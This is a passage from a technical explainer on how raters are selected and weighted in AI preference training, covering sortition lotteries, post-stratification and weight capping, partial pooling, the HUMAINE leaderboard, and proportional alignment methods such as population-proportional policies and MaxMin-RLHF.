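Correa and colleagues proved a limited guarantee for Sampford's method. Suppose the leftover fractions rise for some groups and fall for all others. If there are exactly as many rising groups as leftover places, those groups are at least as likely as before to take all the places between them. Correa and colleagues also conjectured a much broader guarantee, which *Sampford Apportionment Satisfies Threshold Monotonicity* proved in September 2026. If no group in a coalition has its entitlement fall and no group outside it has its entitlement rise, the coalition is at least as likely as before to reach any given number of places.

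For example, suppose two allied groups are entitled to 0.9 of a place each and a third group to 2.2. The allies get two places with probability 0.8. If the allies' entitlements change to 1.03 and 0.92, and the third group's to 2.05, that probability rises to 0.95. One ally is now certain to get a place, so the guarantee has to apply to total places, not just those won by chance.

The proof moves the entitlements gradually from their old to their new values. Between whole numbers, the chance of reaching a given total changes smoothly, and only one term in its rate of change can be negative. That term depends on outcomes in which the coalition is exactly one place short, and a positive term always at least cancels it. When an entitlement reaches a whole number, a place won by chance becomes guaranteed, but the probabilities do not jump.

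A stronger requirement applies when one coalition's entitlements rise and another's fall, whatever happens to everyone else's. The chances of at least one of the two coalitions must then move in the expected direction. The same paper proves that with seven or more groups, no lottery can meet this requirement, satisfy the quota rule and have exact averages.

The proof uses two places, one large group entitled to 0.6 of a place and six small groups entitled to about 0.233 each. The large group gets no place 40% of the time, and two small groups then take both. Suppose two pairs of small groups with no member in common could each win this way. If the large group's entitlement then rises almost to one, while the first pair's entitlements rise slightly and the second pair's fall slightly, two small groups can hardly ever win together. The first pair is therefore less likely to get two places,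 although its entitlements rose. The second pair is more likely to get at least one place, although its entitlements fell, because its two groups now almost never win in the same draw.

Any two winning pairs must therefore share a member, which leaves two cases. In the first, one group belongs to every pair, so it wins at least 40% of the time but is entitled to only 23%. In the second, all the pairs come from the same three groups, which together receive at least 0.8 of a place but are entitled to 0.7. Neither case is possible if each group's average must exactly match its entitlement.

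These coalition results matter little for ordinary preference training, which adds up the raters' losses and has no majority threshold. Avoiding the Alabama paradox is more useful there, and Correa and colleagues show that Sampford's method does not avoid it. Cumulative rounding is the better choice for a growing panel of raters.

### Selecting people with leximin

Sortition chooses the people who fill each group's places. The organizers set recruitment quotas, then use a lottery to select a panel of volunteers that meets them. A volunteer's inclusion probability is their chance of being selected.

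These probabilities usually cannot be equal. Suppose the running example has a pool of 100 people, with 50 from A, 45 from B and 5 from C, and the panel of 20 must contain 9 from A, 9 from B and 2 from C. If the lottery gives members of the same group equal chances, a member of A has an 18% chance of selection, a member of B 20% and a member of C 40%. When the quotas cover several attributes, many lotteries can meet them, and one person's chance of selection can vary greatly from one lottery to another.

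In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) found that older software almost never chose some volunteers. The software picked people one at a time and tried only to avoid breaking a quota later. Their alternative, leximin, maximizes the smallest inclusion probability, then the second smallest, and so on.

Listing every valid panel would take far too long, but a small collection is enough to achieve the fairest probabilities. The algorithm starts with a few panels and finds the fairest lottery over them. It then searches for the panel that would improve fairness most, adds it, and recomputes the lottery, repeating these steps until no other panel would help.

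The researchers compared leximin with the older software on data from ten real assemblies. In one of them, a panel of 110 came from a pool of 1,727, so the average inclusion probability was 6.4%. The lowest probability for anyone in the pool was at most 0.03% with the older software and 2.6% with leximin. Across all ten assemblies, the lowest probability with leximin was between 26% and 65% of the average.

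Leximin controls each person's chance of selection but not which people are selected together. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026) write in *Maximally Random Sortition* that leximin's lotteries use so few panels that some people's selections can be extremely closely linked. Their algorithm makes every valid panel equally likely, as if someone drew panels at random until one met the quotas. It worked on 78 of 86 real selection problems. When they left one attribute out of the quotas, its panels were more likely than leximin's to match the targets for that attribute by chance. But it gives people less equal chances of selection than leximin does.

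### Training on a panel or on its probabilities

Sana and colleagues applied leximin to the PRISM raters. They set quotas for ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age, based on the US adult population. Each category's share of the panel had to be within 10% of its population share in relative terms, except for "Other" and "Prefer not to say", which had no limits. The largest panel that could meet these quotas had 145 members.

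The Hard Panel is one draw from this lottery, while the Soft Panel weights everyone in the pool by inclusion probability. Let $L_i$ be rater $i$'s average loss, $z_i$ the rater's inclusion probability and $n$ the panel size. For a panel $S$, the Hard Panel's loss is the average of $L_i$ over its members. Rater $i$ belongs to the panel in a fraction $z_i$ of draws, so the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S} L_i\right] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i z_i L_i = \frac{\sum_i z_i L_i}{\sum_i z_i}.$$

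The last step holds because the inclusion probabilities always add up to the panel size. This shows that the Soft Panel's loss is the average of the Hard Panel's loss over every possible draw. In the pool of 100 above, members of A, B and C would have weights of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.40. The groups' total weights would be 9, 9 and 2, so C would have exactly 10% of the influence.

The Soft Panel removes the random variation of the lottery but keeps any error in the quotas. If a lottery always selects only the minimum number of women, as the one for Community Alignment did, the weights also give women too little influence. The weights can also reproduce the Alabama paradox. If a developer sets C's quota by the largest-remainder method, C's share of the weight falls from 10.2% to 9.8% when the panel size in the calculation rises from 294 to 295.

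Sana and colleagues trained models on four versions of the data:

| Training data | Raters | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 |
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 |
| US-Rep | 230 | 9,541 |

US-Rep is the subset that PRISM's creators had already balanced to resemble the American population. PRISM participants scored several responses at each turn of a conversation, and the researchers turned each pair of responses with different scores into a comparison. They used DPO to train base Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Every model received 3,538 updates, enough for two passes through the full data.

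The test used a 75-clause constitution for AI behavior. About 1,000 American adults, broadly representative by age, gender, income and region, had proposed and voted on its rules in an earlier project. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each clause, and the trained models and the untrained base model each answered all 3,000. GPT-5.2 then ranked the five answers to each question five times, with the answers presented in a different random order each time.

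A model's score in a ranking is the number of the other four models it beat. The table gives each model's average score. A score of 2 is average.

| Model size | Hard Panel | US-Rep | Soft Panel | Full pool | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.33 | 2.17 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.78 |
| 3 billion | 2.39 | 2.15 | 1.88 | 1.84 | 1.74 |
| 8 billion | 2.46 | 2.12 | 2.01 | 1.93 | 1.49 |

The order is the same at every size, and the Soft Panel's lead over the full pool doubles from 0.038 for the smallest model to 0.076 for the largest. In direct comparisons between the largest models, the Hard Panel beat the full pool 61.8% of the time and US-Rep 57.6% of the time. The Soft Panel beat the full pool only 52.0% of the time.

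### Why the Hard Panel may have done better

At the largest size, the Hard Panel beat the full pool by 0.53 points, while the Soft Panel beat it by only 0.08. The two panels have the same expected loss, so they give each group the same influence on average. Better representation alone should therefore have helped them about equally, so most of the Hard Panel's advantage probably has another cause.

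Luck is one possible explanation, because Sana and colleagues trained on a single draw. If all 1,394 raters had an equal chance of selection, two independently drawn panels would share about 15 of their 145 members. The real probabilities are unequal, which increases the overlap, but another draw could still have produced a very different panel. The published confidence intervals are narrow because they include uncertainty in the rankings but not in the choice of panel.

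Dataset size may also matter, since the two smallest datasets produced the best models. Because the number of updates was fixed, training repeated each Hard Panel comparison about 20 times, compared with twice for the full pool. The smaller datasets also changed the models' parameters more, so the researchers retrained the Hard Panel and US-Rep models with fewer updates to match the total parameter change in the others. The models ranked in the same order and the gaps between them shrank slightly, but training still repeated the Hard Panel's data about 12 times. The experiment did not include a model trained on 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would have helped separate the effect of representation from the effect of a small dataset.

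Only 56 of the 145 raters on the Hard Panel took part in PRISM's American study, while 27 took part in the British one and the rest in others. The quotas matched the panel to American demographics but didn't require its members to live in America, so a Catholic graduate from another country could fill an American Catholic graduate's place. Sana and colleagues included raters from other countries to make the pool large enough, but this weakens the claim that the panel represents American values, particularly since the panel outperformed US-Rep, whose raters all came from the American study.

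The same AI model wrote the questions and judged the answers. Its repeated rankings mostly agreed, and it favored longer answers only slightly, choosing them 53.7% of the time. These results do not show that Americans would have ranked the answers the same way.

The later version, *Pluralistic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, added a second preference dataset and tried other panel sizes and weighting functions. It describes the benefit of sortition as "useful but dataset-dependent". The Hard Panel did best on PRISM, but the Soft Panel was more competitive when selecting a panel meant discarding much higher-quality data. A developer with a small or expensive dataset therefore has more reason to keep all raters and weight them.

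### Misreporting attributes

People from scarce groups are more likely to be selected, so volunteers can gain by falsely claiming to belong to one. Flanigan, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens’ Assemblies*, give the example of a ten-person panel on climate policy. Two places are for people who are less concerned about climate change and eight are for people who are more concerned, but only 4 of the 100 volunteers are less concerned. A volunteer who is more concerned and says so has an 8 in 96 chance of selection, or about 8%. If that volunteer claims to be less concerned, five people compete for the two places and each has a 40% chance.

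No selection method can eliminate this incentive while meeting the quotas, because the groups volunteer at different rates. Leximin can make it much worse. Flanigan and colleagues prove that one volunteer can sometimes go from no chance of selection to certain selection, even in a very large pool.

Their proof uses two attributes, gender and age, with exact quotas of half women and half young people. Suppose nearly all the volunteers are young women, a few are young men or older women, and none are older men. Every young woman on the panel needs an older man to balance her, so no young woman can be selected. If one young woman claims to be an older man, leximin can raise the other young women's chances above zero, but only through panels that include her, so it puts her on every panel.

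A rule that minimizes the largest inclusion probability makes misreporting much less rewarding, and the possible gain shrinks as the pool grows. But it often gives many people no chance at all. Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, propose a compromise called Goldilocks, which in its main version minimizes

$$\frac{\text{largest probability}}{\text{average probability}} + \frac{\text{average probability}}{\text{smallest probability}}.$$

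The first term rises when someone's chance of selection is too high, and the second rises when someone's chance is too low. On most of the real assembly data tested, Goldilocks brought both the largest and the smallest selection probabilities close to their best possible values. Under assumptions set out by de Azevedo and Gölz, no method resists misreporting better than the one that makes every valid panel equally likely.

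This research concerns volunteers for assemblies, and no published study appears to have measured misreporting among people paid to rate AI responses. The PRISM raters had no incentive to misreport their attributes to get onto the Hard Panel, because they had finished their work before it was drawn. Paid raters would have that incentive if a company selected them by lottery and they could guess which groups were scarce. Collecting attributes before announcing the quotas would make guessing harder, though people often know which groups rarely volunteer.

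Under the Soft Panel, a volunteer who gives false answers would gain influence instead of a place on the panel. In the climate example, the dishonest volunteer's ratings would count almost five times as much as they should. A drawn panel might leave that person out, but weighting by inclusion probability includes the error every time.

Developers can manipulate a lottery too, by drawing repeatedly and keeping the panel whose ratings they like best. Baharav and Flanigan describe how assembly organizers rule this out: the organizers publish an anonymized list of panels, usually 1,000, and pick one in a live public draw. Anyone can work out a volunteer's chance of selection by counting the panels that include that person.

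## Weighting the ratings already collected

A company with a finished preference dataset can still change how much each rater counts, although it can no longer choose the raters. The Soft Panel set these weights using selection probabilities from a lottery. Post-stratification calculates them directly from population shares. Because weights can be fractions, there are no leftover places to allocate.

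### Why fractional weights avoid the paradoxes

Suppose group $g$ has $N_g$ people in a population of $N$ and supplies $n_g$ of the $n$ raters. Post-stratification gives each of those raters the weight

$$w_g = \frac{N_g/N}{n_g/n}.$$

Group $g$ has total weight $n_g w_g = nN_g/N$, so the ratio of the totals for groups $g$ and $h$ is always $N_g/N_h$, which depends only on the populations of those two groups.

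This rules out all three paradoxes. Extra raters leave every group's share of influence unchanged, whichever group they come from. If one group grows and another shrinks, the growing group's share rises relative to the other's. Adding a new group reduces the existing groups' shares by the same percentage, so none of them gains at another's expense.

The result holds only for weighting on one attribute, and only if every group has at least one rater. Raking matches targets for several attributes at once, but a new age target can shift influence between young women and young men.

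A group's share is stable, but the weight of each person in it depends on who else took part. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) describes seven CBS polls from the week before the 1988 US presidential election. The polls had identical designs, but a man's weight relative to a woman's ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 because each sample happened to contain a different proportion of men.

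The population figures also need to be current. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (Song and Hong, 2026) compares a million AI-generated profiles of South Koreans with official statistics from different dates. People aged 70 and over made up 15.2% of registered adults in January 2025 and 16.3% in April 2026. A developer still using the older figure would understate this group's share by 1.1 percentage points, while losing one place on a panel of 145 would reduce it by about 0.7 points.

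### The cost in precision

Suppose group C, with 10% of the population, supplies only 5 of 300 raters, while A supplies 148 and B 147. Each of C's raters needs a weight of 6, and everyone else gets about 0.92.

If all ratings have the same variance $v$, their weighted average has variance $v\sum w^2/(\sum w)^2$. An unweighted average of $m$ ratings has variance $v/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

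$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

Here the effective sample size is $300^2/427$, or about 211, so the weighted average is only as precise as one from 211 equally weighted raters. C's five raters account for 42% of the average's variance. If C had supplied 30 raters, and A and B 135 each, all the weights would be 1 and weighting would lose no precision.

The survey statistician Leslie Kish expressed the loss as a "design effect" of $1 + \text{CV}^2$, where CV is the standard deviation of the weights divided by their mean (*weightflow*, 2026). The formula assumes that the weights are unrelated to the ratings (*balance*, 2023).

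The estimate can still be biased with an effective size of 211, since the five raters may not resemble the rest of C. Song and Hong cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error.

### Capping large weights

Survey organizations often limit extreme weights. *Health Estimate Differences Between Six Independent Web Surveys* (2023) caps weights at 10 because the original weights would have substantially increased sampling error. According to CDC's *2022 Weighting Description*, a large American health survey lowers extremely high weights and raises extremely low ones.

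If the company caps weights at 3, C's raters have a total weight of 15, compared with 270 for everyone else. C then has about 5.3% of the influence instead of 10%, and the effective sample size rises to 278.

Whether this improves an estimate depends on how different C's opinions are. The table shows the typical error, in percentage points, when estimating what share of the population prefers response X. As in earlier examples, 80% of A and 40% of B prefer it.

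| Weighting | C's influence | Error if 10% of C prefers X | Error if 50% of C prefers X |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7% | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Capped at 3 | 5.3% | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Full | 10% | 2.7 | 3.2 |

Full weighting is the best option when C differs sharply from the other groups and the worst when it does not. The company cannot easily tell whether C differs, because it has ratings from only five members of C. If raters are an authority, the cap is hard to defend either way, because it removes nearly half of C's influence to make an average less variable.

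A cap also makes a group's influence depend on the size of the pool again. If 5 of 150 raters are from C, each needs a weight of exactly 3, so C still has its full 10%. If the company then recruits only from A and B, C's share falls to 5.3% at 300 raters and 2.7% at 600. This is a gradual version of the Alabama paradox, which the company can avoid by recruiting from C at the same rate as from the other groups.

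### Merging small groups

Another way to avoid large weights is to merge a small group with a similar one and give everyone in the merged group the same weight. In *Cell collapsing in poststratification*, Kim, Li and Valliant (2008) describe this as standard practice when a group has too few people or needs too large a weight. They warn that merging can raise or lower an estimate's variance and may also increase its bias.

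NCES, the US agency for education statistics, applies limits of this kind when it adjusts its national school tests for students who did not take part. It merges any group with fewer than 20 participating students or an adjustment factor above 2. In public schools, it merges racial and ethnic groups first, then combines boys with girls, and later combines ages.

Suppose a developer of preference data adopts the same two limits and merges C with B when C fails either of them. The pool has 150 raters from A, 131 from B and 19 from C. C is one rater short, so the developer merges it with B and divides the combined group's 55% of the weight equally among its 150 raters. C's 19 raters then have 7.0% of the total weight. If one more person from C joins, the groups separate and C's share rises to 10%. B's share falls by the same three percentage points, even though it still has 131 raters.

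The limit on weights can cause all three paradoxes. The next example has a population of a million, with 190 raters from A, 190 from B and 20 from C, so C's weight is exactly 2, the highest allowed. Each row after the first makes one change to this starting point.

| Change | Weight C would need | C's influence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.000 | 10.0% |
| A gains one rater | 2.005 | 5.2% |
| C grows from 100,000 people to 101,000, and B shrinks from 450,000 to 449,000 | 2.020 | 5.2% |
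| A new group of 49,000 people joins with 20 raters | 2.002 | 5.0% |

Adding one rater to the pool cuts C's influence almost in half. The same happens when C's population grows and B's shrinks, and B gains what C loses. The new group is entitled to 19.6 raters at the existing rate and brings 20, yet when it joins, between four and five percentage points of influence move from C to B. By comparison, under the largest-remainder method C lost only one of its 30 places when the panel grew from 294 to 295.

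Fractional weights therefore don't prevent sudden jumps in a group's influence if a whole-number threshold decides which groups get their own weight. The developer can prevent these jumps by fixing the groups before collecting data and keeping those groups when the counts change. *Prevalence and trend estimation from observational data with highly variable post-stratification weights* (2016) notes that capping can be seen as a special case of merging. Unlike merging at a threshold, however, capping changes a group's influence gradually.

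### Raters who do more of the work

Post-stratification as described above counts people, but a preference dataset is a list of comparisons, and some people make far more of them than others. For Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), roughly 20 crowdworkers supplied about 80% of the data. Zhang and colleagues count 115 raters in that project's public dataset. If both figures describe the same people, the average rater among the busiest 20 had 19 times the influence of the average rater among the rest, and the effective number of raters was at most 31.

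In Community Alignment, the median rater made 67 comparisons, close to the average of about 65, which suggests a more even spread.

Suppose group C supplies 30 of 300 raters, and they make 20 comparisons each while everyone else makes 10. If every comparison counts equally, C has 18% of the influence. Averaging each rater's loss, as Sana and colleagues did, reduces its share to 10%.

A developer could instead apply post-stratification to the comparisons. Each group would then have the right total weight, but raters who made more comparisons would have more influence within their group. If one of C's five raters made 60 comparisons and the other four made 10 each, the first would have 60% of C's influence, and the group would effectively have 2.5 raters.

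To illustrate the choice between counting people and counting their output, *Whose?* gives the example of an AI assistant that learns from academics' reviews of one another's papers. Senior academics may write more because they have more time, while people with heavy teaching loads or children to care for write less. Counting output would give senior academics more influence for reasons unrelated to their expertise.

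The statistical argument for giving busy raters some extra weight is that their opinions are better measured. Suppose people's underlying opinions have variance $\tau^2$, and a single rating varies around its rater's opinion with variance $\sigma^2$. The average of one person's $m$ ratings then has variance $\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m$, and the most precise overall average weights each person by

$$\frac{1}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/m}.$$

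If $\tau^2$ is a tenth of $\sigma^2$, someone with 100 ratings should count about 1.8 times as much as someone with 10. Counting every rating equally would make the ratio 10. The more people truly disagree, the closer the best weights are to equal. If raters are an authority, each should count equally, no matter how many ratings they made.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compares the two ways of counting on 44 cases in which a rater had scored similar items inconsistently. The average gap between the scores was 35.0 points when every case counted equally and 33.2 when every rater did. Within each of the paper's four categories of inconsistency, the two averages differed by less than half a point. The choice made little difference there, but 44 cases of inconsistent scoring are weak evidence about whole datasets, especially ones in which a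 few people gave most of the ratings.

### Partial pooling

Merging treats a small group as either completely separate or identical to its neighbor. Partial pooling estimates a group's opinion by mixing its own average with the overall average, and relies more on the group's own average when it has more raters. In a simple version, the group's own average gets the weight

$$\lambda_g = \frac{n_g}{n_g + k},$$

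and the overall average gets $1-\lambda_g$. Here $k$ is the variance of opinion within groups divided by the variance between groups. If $k$ is 5, a group with 5 raters gets a $\lambda$ of 0.5, one with 20 gets 0.8 and one with 148 gets 0.97.

Gelman shows that this has roughly the same effect as moving each rater's post-stratification weight toward 1 by the same proportion:

$$\lambda_g w_g + (1-\lambda_g).$$

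The weight on each of C's five raters, out of 300 in total, falls from 6 to 3.5, which gives C about 6.1% of the influence. A sixth rater would raise that to about 6.6%. C's share doesn't jump suddenly because there is no threshold, but C still gets its full share only if it has enough raters.

Partial pooling is most useful with many small groups. In a survey of 2,002 people described in *Bayesian hierarchical weighting adjustment and survey inference* (2017), most combinations of attributes had few or no respondents. The paper criticizes the usual practice of merging such groups without theoretical justification. Partial pooling can produce an estimate even for a combination with no respondents. However, *Comment* (2007), a reply to Gelman, points out that the method assumes the population of every combination is known, which may be unrealistic when there are many small ones.

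But pooling makes a distinctive group look more like everyone else. Suppose only 10% of C prefers response X, as before. Estimates from C's five raters alone would average 10%, while partially pooled estimates would average about 30%. Partial pooling raises the typical error for C from 13 percentage points to 21. If 50% of C preferred X, close to the overall average, pooling would instead cut the typical error from 22 points to 14.

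Pooling therefore reduces error across many groups overall, but increases it for some groups with unusual views. The effect is strongest for groups with the fewest raters, which are often the hardest to recruit. A developer who sees only the pooled estimates could conclude that such a group mostly agrees with everyone else. Publishing each group's unpooled average and number of raters alongside the pooled figure would make this mistake less likely.

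Gelman also notes that how much to pool depends on the question, because groups differ more on some questions than on others. C's influence would therefore vary from prompt to prompt. That is reasonable if its ratings are treated as evidence about opinion, but odd if its raters are meant to have a fixed share of authority.

### HUMAINE

HUMAINE, a project that ranks language models, is the fullest example of these methods applied to judgments of AI responses. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), who work at Prolific, used the company's platform to recruit 23,404 people in the US and the UK. Each participant chose a topic, talked with two anonymous models at once for at least three turns, and then compared them on five measures, including an overall winner. The study covered 28 models.

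The researchers recruited for 22 overlapping groups based on age, ethnicity and politics within each country. They aimed for balanced numbers, and each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Balanced numbers distort the population average, so they corrected it with census weights.

Participants could take part once for each group they belonged to and return for later rounds. Because the analysis pooled all the comparisons, people who took part more often could have more influence. The overall effect cannot have been large, however, because the dataset's 119,890 judgments, at five per comparison, make up only about 24,000 comparisons, barely more than one per participant.

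The analysis extends the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. It gives model $i$ a general skill, $\theta_i$, and an adjustment, $u_{i,g}$, for each demographic group $g$. A participant's age, ethnic and political adjustments are added together. Partial pooling keeps the adjustments close to zero unless the data support larger ones. The model's skill for the whole population is then

$$\theta_i + \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}\sum_g W_g\,u_{i,g},$$

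where $W_g$ is the group's census share and the shares add up to 1 within each attribute. Dividing by $\sqrt{3}$ keeps the combined effect of three attributes on the same scale as the effect of one.

Recruiting more people from a group makes its adjustments more accurate without changing its census weight, so the Alabama paradox cannot affect the weights. Pooling could still reduce the influence of a group with little data, but this matters less for groups with at least 1,848 comparisons each.

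Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The rest of the ranking depended more on who was judging. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 or over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

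These shifts suggest that developers should prioritize age when choosing which attributes to weight. But many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate statistically, so small differences in score could have moved them several places. The study also left out gender and education, which might matter as much as age.

HUMAINE's model adds together separate effects for age, ethnicity and politics. A Black supporter of Reform UK, a right-wing party, gets the adjustment for Black participants plus the one for Reform supporters, so the model leaves out any view particular to people who are both. Petrova and colleagues checked whether the effects do add up by looking at how often participants declared a tie. Among Americans, combinations of age and politics accounted for 7% of the variation in tie rates between groups. Combinations of politics and ethnicity accounted for 41% in the US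 and 50% in the UK, where one combination's tie rate differed by 8.5 percentage points from the rate predicted by adding the separate effects.

Some of that difference may be due to chance, because the data included only 26 observations from Black supporters of Reform UK. Tie rates are also an indirect test, since two groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer different models. The researchers kept the simpler model partly because 47% of the three-way combinations of age, ethnicity and politics had fewer than 100 observations.

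## From a group's weight to the model's behaviour

A group can have the correct weight and still have much more or much less influence over the trained model than that weight implies. Suppose everyone in group A prefers response X to response Y, and everyone in B and C prefers Y. With correct weights, 45% of the ratings favor X and 55% favor Y, so the reward model scores Y slightly higher. A policy (a rule for how often to give each response) that maximizes the average reward then gives Y every time, so group A never gets the response it prefers, despite having 45% of the weight.

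On another prompt, C might side with A, and then B gets nothing. C decides the outcome whenever A and B disagree, because their weights cancel out. It would decide just as often with 1% of the weight or with 49%, so raising its share from 5% to 10% would change nothing on these prompts. Real groups are less united. If members disagree within each group, C's weight affects how much it shifts the total, but the policy may still always give the answer that a narrow majority prefers.

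### How strongly training favors the majority

Training rarely maximizes reward outright, because it also keeps the model close to its starting point. If $p$ is the share of ratings that favor Y, the DPO loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(Y)}{\pi(X)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(Y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(X)}\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the starting model gives X and Y equally often and 55% of the ratings favor Y. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model gives Y 55% of the time, which is exactly proportional. With $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, it gives Y 88% of the time. If the starting model instead gave Y only 10% of the time, the trained model would give Y 45% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$, even though most ratings favor Y.

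Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove a related result for models that choose between two responses with the probabilities a fitted reward model predicts. Such a model has the same effect on each person's average welfare as picking a random rater for each prompt and following that rater's choice. The proof assumes that people's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features and that training prompts resemble those in use. Fitting makes the model's choices match the raters' choices on average along every feature, and linearity means that welfare depends only on those averages.

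A group that supplies 10% of the ratings on every prompt would therefore, in effect, make the decision 10% of the time. Fitting a reward model preserves the groups' shares in this average sense, but pushing the policy toward the highest reward undoes this.

The lottery ignores how strongly people prefer one response to another. If most people slightly prefer one response and a few strongly prefer the other, the majority usually wins and the total loss can be large. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this loss has no upper limit, but it was modest in the four datasets they tested.

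### Population-proportional alignment

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (ICLR 2026) proposes a policy that gives each response roughly in proportion to the share of raters who like it best. The method groups raters by favorite response, not by demographics. It infers each group's size from raters' comparisons, without knowing who made them.

Suppose the running example has three responses. Group A ranks them X, Y, Z, group B ranks them Y, X, Z, and group C ranks them Z, Y, X. Anyone whose favorite is X will choose X in every comparison, so X's supporters cannot outnumber the people who choose it in its worst matchup. The method calculates this upper limit for each response $y_i$:

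$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j), \qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}.$$

| Response | Share whose favorite it is | Upper limit $u_i$ | Proportional policy | Reward-maximizing policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 45% | 45% | 41% | 0% |
| Y | 45% | 55% | 50% | 100% |
| Z | 10% | 10% | 9% | 0% |

Y gets slightly too much because C's members choose it over X, and the comparisons alone cannot show that they like Z even better. With only two responses, the limits are exact. In this section's opening example, the policy would give X 45% of the time and Y 55%.

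Some of the information cannot be recovered. If half of raters rank the responses X, Y, Z and the other half rank them Z, Y, X, every comparison is a tie. The same is true if half rank them Y, X, Z and half rank them Z, X, Y, even though X is then nobody's favorite. The researchers prove that with $M$ responses, no method based only on comparisons can guarantee every group more than $2/M$ of its proportional share.

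They test voting rules against four axioms:

- **Monotonicity:** if some raters move a response up their rankings, the policy doesn't give it less often.
- **Pareto efficiency:** if everyone prefers one response to another, the policy gives the preferred one at least as often.
- **Population-proportional alignment:** every group's favorite gets at least some guaranteed fraction of the group's population share.
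- **Population-bounded manipulability:** a group that misreports its preferences can raise its favorite's probability only up to a limit that depends on the group's size.

The new method satisfies all four. Standard RLHF without a penalty for leaving the starting point satisfies only the first two. It is equivalent to the Borda rule, which scores each response by the average number of others it beats across raters' rankings and always picks the highest-scoring one. Nash learning from human feedback, which searches for a policy that no other policy can beat by majority preference, satisfies only Pareto efficiency.

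An example from the paper shows how a group can manipulate the Borda rule. Of the raters, 30% rank three responses 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and the remaining 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Response 1 wins with a score of 1.30 against 1.20 for response 2. If the 45% group falsely puts response 1 last, that response's score falls to 0.85 and response 2 wins every time. Under the new method, a group with population share $w$ cannot push its favorite above $(1+w)/2$. This limit is loose for a small group, but the paper also gives a tighter one, which is 10% for group C in the table above.

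A developer may still want to favor responses with broad support. The researchers prove that no rule can guarantee proportional alignment and also always choose a response that beats every other by majority vote. They offer a compromise:

$$\pi(y_i) \propto u_i\,e^{\kappa u_i}.$$

At $\kappa = 0$ this is the proportional policy. As $\kappa$ grows, small groups lose out first, and the policy approaches one that always gives the majority winner. In the running example, $\kappa = 10$ raises Y from 50% to 77% and cuts Z from 9% to 0.2%.

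In the first experiment, the researchers used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. They measured how often each policy's choice beat a randomly chosen movie. They also measured the smallest fraction of its proportional share that any movie received under each policy. The proportional policy won 60% of comparisons and gave every movie at least 49% of its share on average. RLHF won 78% but gave some movies nothing.

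The results were weaker when the researchers trained a Qwen language model with 3 billion parameters. On questions about favorite colors with simulated raters, the proportional setting gave one color only 9% of its share, compared with zero under DPO. On two sets of simulated preferences about writing, the figures were 14% and 50%, compared with 13% and 38% for DPO. In these two tests, GPT-4.1 supplied the preferences and classified the trained model's responses, which added noise. The experiments therefore support the theory more strongly for a short list of options than for open-ended text.

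Proportional alignment does not replace demographic weights. If A supplies too many comparisons, the method will reproduce that excess. It also protects opinions rather than demographic groups, so C's members benefit as a group only if they have similar favourites.

### Taking turns across prompts

A developer can share influence across many prompts instead of randomizing the response to each one. Peters proposes a voting rule for this purpose, under which a 40% minority gets its way on about 40% of prompts.

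The Swedish mathematician Phragmén devised his rule for parliamentary elections in 1894. It tracks how often each voter has been happy with past decisions and favors options popular with voters who have been happy less often. If 30% of voters share at least one approved option in every decision, they will be happy with at least 30% of the decisions.

This makes prompts much like parliamentary seats. If A, B and C always want different responses, Phragmén's rule divides the prompts by Jefferson's method, so 20 prompts split 9, 9 and 2, and C first gets the response it wants on the ninth prompt. If B and C always agree, they share 11 prompts and A gets 9.

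Peters lists several obstacles. The dataset must identify each rater across prompts, yet each person can rate only a few. Training a reward model on the results might smooth away the proportionality. Preferences also mix taste with judgments of quality, and a minority that gets arithmetic wrong should not get its answer on a proportional share of prompts. In an experiment with judgments about self-driving car accidents, Peters and two co-authors found that proportional voting reflected several perspectives, while Borda-style voting and a single model trained on everyone's answers favored the majority. They did not test whether a language model would preserve this difference after training.

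### Protecting the worst-off group

Other methods ignore population shares and improve results for whichever group does worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, examine the best known, MaxMin-RLHF. It fits a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group and chooses the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\; \min_g\; \Big(\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_g(y)\big] - \beta\,D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})\Big),$$

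where $D$ measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model.

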